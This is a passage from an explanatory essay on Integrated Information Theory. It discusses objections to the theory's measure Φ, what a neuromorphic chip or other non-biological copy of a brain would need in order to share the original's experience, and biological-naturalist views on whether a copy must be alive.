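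The grid has a high Φ because it is hard to divide. Cutting a square grid of n gates down the middle severs about √n connections, and Aaronson estimates that Φ, in the version he used, grows at about that rate. A grid of a million gates would have a Φ on the order of a thousand, although it does nothing we would call intelligent. The same gates in a line would have a tiny Φ, because a line of any length can be cut at a single point. Such grids are among the devices that Doerig and colleagues would insert into a network to raise its Φ without changing what it does.

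Tononi holds that facts should overrule intuitions, as they did when people found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replies that we can't yet do this with consciousness, because we have no agreed definition to test our intuitions against. Instead, we judge definitions by clear cases, such as that people are conscious and walls are not, just as we would reject a new thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice. Kleiner and Hoel think that strange predictions alone don't count against a theory, since a prediction must be compared with something independent. Aaronson's clear cases are meant to provide that comparison, but they do so only for someone who is as sure that the grid isn't conscious as that boiling water is hotter than ice. We can feel the heat of boiling water, but we have no such direct evidence about the grid.

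Tononi also supports his view with the experience of looking at a blank wall. We experience many locations at once, each at some distance and in some direction from the others, and he thinks a grid's causal structure contains matching relations. Barrett and colleagues consider this link between grid-like networks and the experience of space a notable achievement, and say no other major theory explains it. Aaronson asks why our equally structured experience of a rope doesn't show that a line of gates is conscious. This is a good objection to using the blank wall as evidence that grids are conscious, but it has less force against the more modest claim that grid-like areas in a brain, as part of a larger complex, explain why space looks extended to us.

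Aaronson's sharpest point concerns the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex. People who lose it remain conscious with little change. Tononi counts this in IIT's favour, because the cerebellum consists of modules with few connections between them and so should integrate little information. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious. It could have an experience of its own that we never report, and anyone who dismisses that as too implausible is relying on the kind of intuition that Tononi rejected for the grid. Aaronson is right, but what people say after losing the cerebellum still suggests that it is not part of the complex that has their experience. IIT's proponents have only the theory to support their further claim that it has no rich experience of its own, as with their claim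 about the grid.

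## Which physical copies could share the original's experience?

According to IIT, being biological does not in itself contribute to a system's consciousness. If the theory is true, a non-biological copy of a brain could have the brain's experience, and we can derive what the copy would have to preserve.

### What a copy has to preserve

Since IIT identifies an experience with a cause-effect structure, a copy can share the original's experience only if its physical units correspond one to one with the original's and respond to one another with the same probabilities. A unit can be a group of smaller parts if the group meets IIT's rules for macro units.

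The copy also needs feedback in its wiring, because every part of a complex must both affect the rest and be affected by it. A copy with the right units would already have this feedback, but feedback is easier to check, since we can see from a wiring diagram if it is missing, without measuring any probabilities. Feedback in the program is not enough, because IIT analyses the hardware.

A copy whose units perfectly match the original's can still fail to share its experience because of the exclusion rule, which requires that no overlapping set, whether finer, coarser or larger, have a φs as high as the copy's. Suppose engineers built each of the swap pair's two units from a group of parts, and each group had an internal φs of 3 ibits. The groups would exchange states exactly as A and B do, but because each group's φs would exceed the pair's 2 ibits, the machine would have two experiences instead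 of the pair's one. A copy with dense connections to other machinery could also merge into a larger system. Tononi and Koch argue that two people in conversation don't merge, because together they are much less integrated than either brain is alone.

People have proposed several kinds of copy, and the evidence about them varies:

| Copy | What the calculations show | What IIT's proponents expect |
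|---|---|---|
| software on a conventional processor | no match, for idealised machines like the 117-unit computer | no match on real computers either |
| neuromorphic chip with one circuit per neuron | no calculation for such a chip | left open |
| neuromorphic chip whose circuits update many neurons in turn | no calculation for such a chip, but small clocked machines break up | left open |
| brain with a chip in place of each neuron | a match, if each chip is a legitimate unit with the neuron's transition probabilities | a conscious system, if its causal structure is similar enough |

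### Software on a conventional processor

Grain is also part of why Tononi and Koch expect real computers to break up. They think the sparse connections between gates probably make integrated information highest at the fast time scale of the computer's clock. A simulated neuron takes many clock ticks to update, so if they are right, systems at this finer grain would exclude the simulated brain even if its neurons were legitimate units.

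Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, go further and state that an exact brain simulation on digital hardware would have a Φ of about zero. They reason, without calculating it, that exclusion would put the maximum at individual feed-forward gates. This can't be quite right, because a gate that gets no feedback from its own output has a φs of 0. The small complexes in the 117-unit computer included registers and the clock, which have feedback loops.

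### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips contain artificial neurons and synapses. Brinz (2026) describes several designs in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*. In 1991 Mahowald and Douglas built an analog circuit that responds to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron. More recent chips use memristors as synapses. A memristor's conductivity depends on the current that has flowed through it, so it can store the strength of a connection in the connection itself.

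If every neuron has its own circuit, and the circuits act on one another directly, the chip has the feedback that software lacks. But this doesn't guarantee that it has the original's cause-effect structure, as a small invented example shows. We build each unit of the swap pair from two gates in a row. The input gate copies the partner's output gate, and the output gate copies the input gate of its own unit. The two output gates then exchange states every two ticks.

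The four gates form a ring, which under IIT 4.0 is a complex with a φs of 2 ibits, the same as the swap pair. But the ring has four distinctions, compared with the swap pair's two. Each distinction in the ring has its cause on one gate and its effect on another, whereas in the swap pair both are on the same unit. Treating each pair of gates as one macro unit doesn't make the ring match the swap pair, because signals within each pair of gates run only one way. So a copy built from dedicated circuits can be a single complex and still have a different experience from the original.

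To avoid this, each circuit also needs internal feedback, which real neurons seem to have. In the equations of a brain model that Brinz analyses, a neuron's membrane voltage affects a variable for the currents through the membrane, and that variable affects the voltage in return. An analog circuit with a separate physical quantity for each variable could have the same loop. It is unknown whether the circuit would then qualify as a macro unit, and whether such units would score higher than the transistors inside them.

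The word "neuromorphic" also covers digital hardware that works quite differently. Brinz says SpiNNaker2, a large system under construction, has up to ten million hardware "neurons", about as many as a zebrafish has, but SpiNNaker2's designers describe it as a system of ten million processor cores.

A chip can save space by keeping the states of many neurons in memory while one circuit updates them in turn. A neuron's stored state can't change between its turns. If each turn lasts one tick and a neuron never has two turns in a row, its memory cells were closed on the last tick or will be closed on the next. The argument about the clocked version of the swap machine then applies, so no complex can contain the stored states of two neurons.

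This inference holds for an idealised deterministic chip under IIT 4.0, and real chips would need their own analysis. It also applies to a chip with one circuit per neuron if a clock makes every circuit wait between updates. The inference depends on whether the circuits act on one another at every step, which having a separate circuit for each neuron doesn't ensure.

### Replacing the neurons one at a time

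The philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn imagined microchips that gradually replace a person's neurons while preserving the causal relations between them. This is the most favourable case for a copy under IIT, because the chips would preserve the neurons' interactions as well as their behaviour. However, a chip with only one-way circuitry inside would not be a legitimate macro unit.

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) reversed Pylyshyn's experiment by keeping the neurons and removing their influence on one another. They simulated a small visual system with five cortical neurons. Green light made all five fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the neurons' voltages under green light and replayed them through a simulated voltage clamp, an amplifier that injects current whenever a neuron deviates from a set voltage.

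When they showed the green light again during the replay, the amplifier injected no current, because the neurons were already repeating the recorded activity. But with the amplifier on, the neurons would have followed the green pattern whatever light was shown. Gidon and colleagues present this as a paradox for computational functionalism, because the computation changes while the brain's activity does not.

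IIT has the same odd implication. If the clamp fixes each neuron's next state, changing the other neurons' states makes no difference to that state, so the five neurons can't form a complex. In a conscious brain, this would mean that switching on an amplifier that injects nothing ends the experience. IIT's proponents already accept a similar result for disabling silent neurons, but critics may reasonably count the implication against the theory.

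Tononi and Koch suggest a test in which someone connects a neuromorphic microcircuit to their own brain without replacing any of it. Their experience should change if the circuit joins the complex, but not otherwise. Engineers have taken a first step towards such hardware by connecting an organic device directly to dopamine-releasing cells, as Brinz describes. However, as with disabling silent neurons, a functionalist could attribute any new report to the change in the brain's activity.

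### Why nobody can compute φs for a real chip or brain

To show that a set of units is a complex, an analyst needs its TPM, its weakest cut and the φs of every overlapping set. The work grows very quickly with the number of binary units:

| Units | States | Entries in the TPM | Ways to divide the units into two or more parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 115,974 |
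| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion | about 52 trillion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵ |

The last column understates the number of partitions, because for each part the analyst must try cutting the inputs, the outputs and both. The search must also cover every subset of the units and every legitimate grouping at a coarser grain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even if each had only two states, the number of joint states would be about 26 billion digits long, and the analyst would have to put the brain into every one of those states to fill in the TPM.

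A single cut that makes no difference can be enough to show that a set of units is not a complex. This helps explain why there are general arguments that clocked computers would not share the original's experience, but no proof that any brain-like chip would.

*Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (2024) outlines a hypothetical process for building conscious machines by training networks of spiking artificial neurons, on neuromorphic hardware, to have a high Φ. Calculating Φ takes so much computation that the training would have to rely on a proxy. Even if it worked, a high Φ would not make the network a copy of anything, since a copy needs the original's structure.

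### Simulating a brain and duplicating it

Brinz distinguishes simulations from duplicates without using IIT. On this account, a scientific model consists of a mathematical structure and statements of which measurable properties its variables represent and which causal processes its rules describe. A simulation only needs states that map onto the mathematical structure, while a duplicate must also have the properties and work by the processes that the model specifies.

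Brinz illustrates this with a model in which fire spreads between neighbouring trees. A laptop running the model simulates a forest fire. Students can also run the model by lighting and removing candles on a chessboard according to its rules. The flames are real, but the students' decisions spread the fire. If the students instead set out matches so close together that each lights the next, they have a duplicate, because heat spreads the fire as it does in a forest.

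To find out what this means for brains, Brinz takes a 2008 model by Izhikevich and Edelman, with a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses, and derives six criteria. Existing devices seem to meet most of them separately:

| A duplicate brain needs | Example of existing technology |
|---|---|
| vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons and synapses | SpiNNaker2, for the numbers |
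| neuron-like parts with spiking voltages | the 1991 silicon neuron |
| dynamics based on the transport of ions | a chip that processes signals with ion concentrations |
| synapse-like parts that depend on dopamine and enzymes | the organic device connected to living cells, for dopamine |
| short-term and long-term changes in the synapses | memristors |
| appropriate connections among all the parts | possibly none |

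No existing device comes close to meeting all six, and Brinz expects that a fuller analysis would add more.

Under IIT, much of this list is unnecessary, since a chip would not need ions, dopamine or enzymes if its transition probabilities matched the brain's. The connections matter directly. IIT also has an exclusion requirement, which has no counterpart among the six criteria. A duplicate in Brinz's sense could therefore have a different cause-effect structure from the brain, especially since it need only match the brain in the respects relevant to a particular model.

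Brinz also considers a less demanding kind of copy, which duplicates only the brain's computations as a simple neural network model describes them. Any measurable quantity can then represent a neuron's activity, as long as it varies in proportion to that activity. Voltages and memristor resistances can do this, so Brinz regards analog memristive chips as candidates for small networks. A digital computer fails because it stores each activity level as a pattern of bits, so no voltage varies in proportion to the stored number. It also fails because the memory cells for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected ones.

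IIT's proponents would agree with the complaint about causal contact but not the one about proportion. Two digital gates that copy each other have exactly the same structure as the swap pair, and under IIT, their being digital is not a problem.

### Must a copy be alive?

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels at which one can describe a system: its behaviour, its computations, its intrinsic causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relations with its environment. Their results depend heavily on which level matters for consciousness. Their illustrative estimates for current large language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions, and they warn against treating this as an established range. IIT's conditions for a copy concern causal structure, but other opponents of digital replicas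 think a copy must also share something with living organisms.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On this view, life need not be carbon-based, so an artificial organism could be conscious. But a chip that wasn't alive would have no experience, even if it matched a brain neuron for neuron and met all of IIT's conditions.

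Seth argues partly from the limits of digital computation. Digital computers can generally only approximate continuous and random processes, and what they compute depends on the order of the steps, not their exact timing. Brains may rely on electromagnetic fields, fine timing and freely diffusing chemicals. If consciousness depends on any of these, a digital simulation could lack it whatever its φs. But this only shows that computation might leave out something important. An analog copy could include many of these processes without being alive. Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like brains or more like living things.

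Hinrichs and colleagues propose physical conditions that a system must meet before it is even a candidate for life or consciousness:

- Usable energy flows through it continuously.
- It produces entropy, so its processes are irreversible.
- Its own past predicts its future much better than its surroundings do.
- The flow of energy actively reduces its loss of information.
- Noise affects its organisation without destroying it.

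They regard these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Their main example is a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas in which grains of dust can form helical structures. These structures disperse as soon as charged particles stop flowing, whereas a simulation of the same plasma can be paused indefinitely. A copy of a brain would therefore have to maintain itself through a continuous flow of energy and risk falling apart without it. IIT has no such requirement, since its calculation doesn't include what keeps the units working.

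The fact that a computer can be paused seems a weak reason to exclude it while it is running. A running processor also uses energy and gives off heat, and common memory chips quickly lose their contents unless the machine keeps refreshing them. The main argument against computers has to be that they don't maintain their own organisation. Hinrichs and colleagues haven't yet found a way to measure this kind of self-maintenance. They compared a convection pattern that depends on outside driving with a self-maintaining chemical pattern. Their measure of closure, or how far a system determines its own future, barely distinguished the two, and their measures of information maintenance and noise sensitivity differed in the opposite direction to what they had predicted. They attribute these results to the single quantity they tracked, and don't claim to have measured a separation between the two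 patterns.
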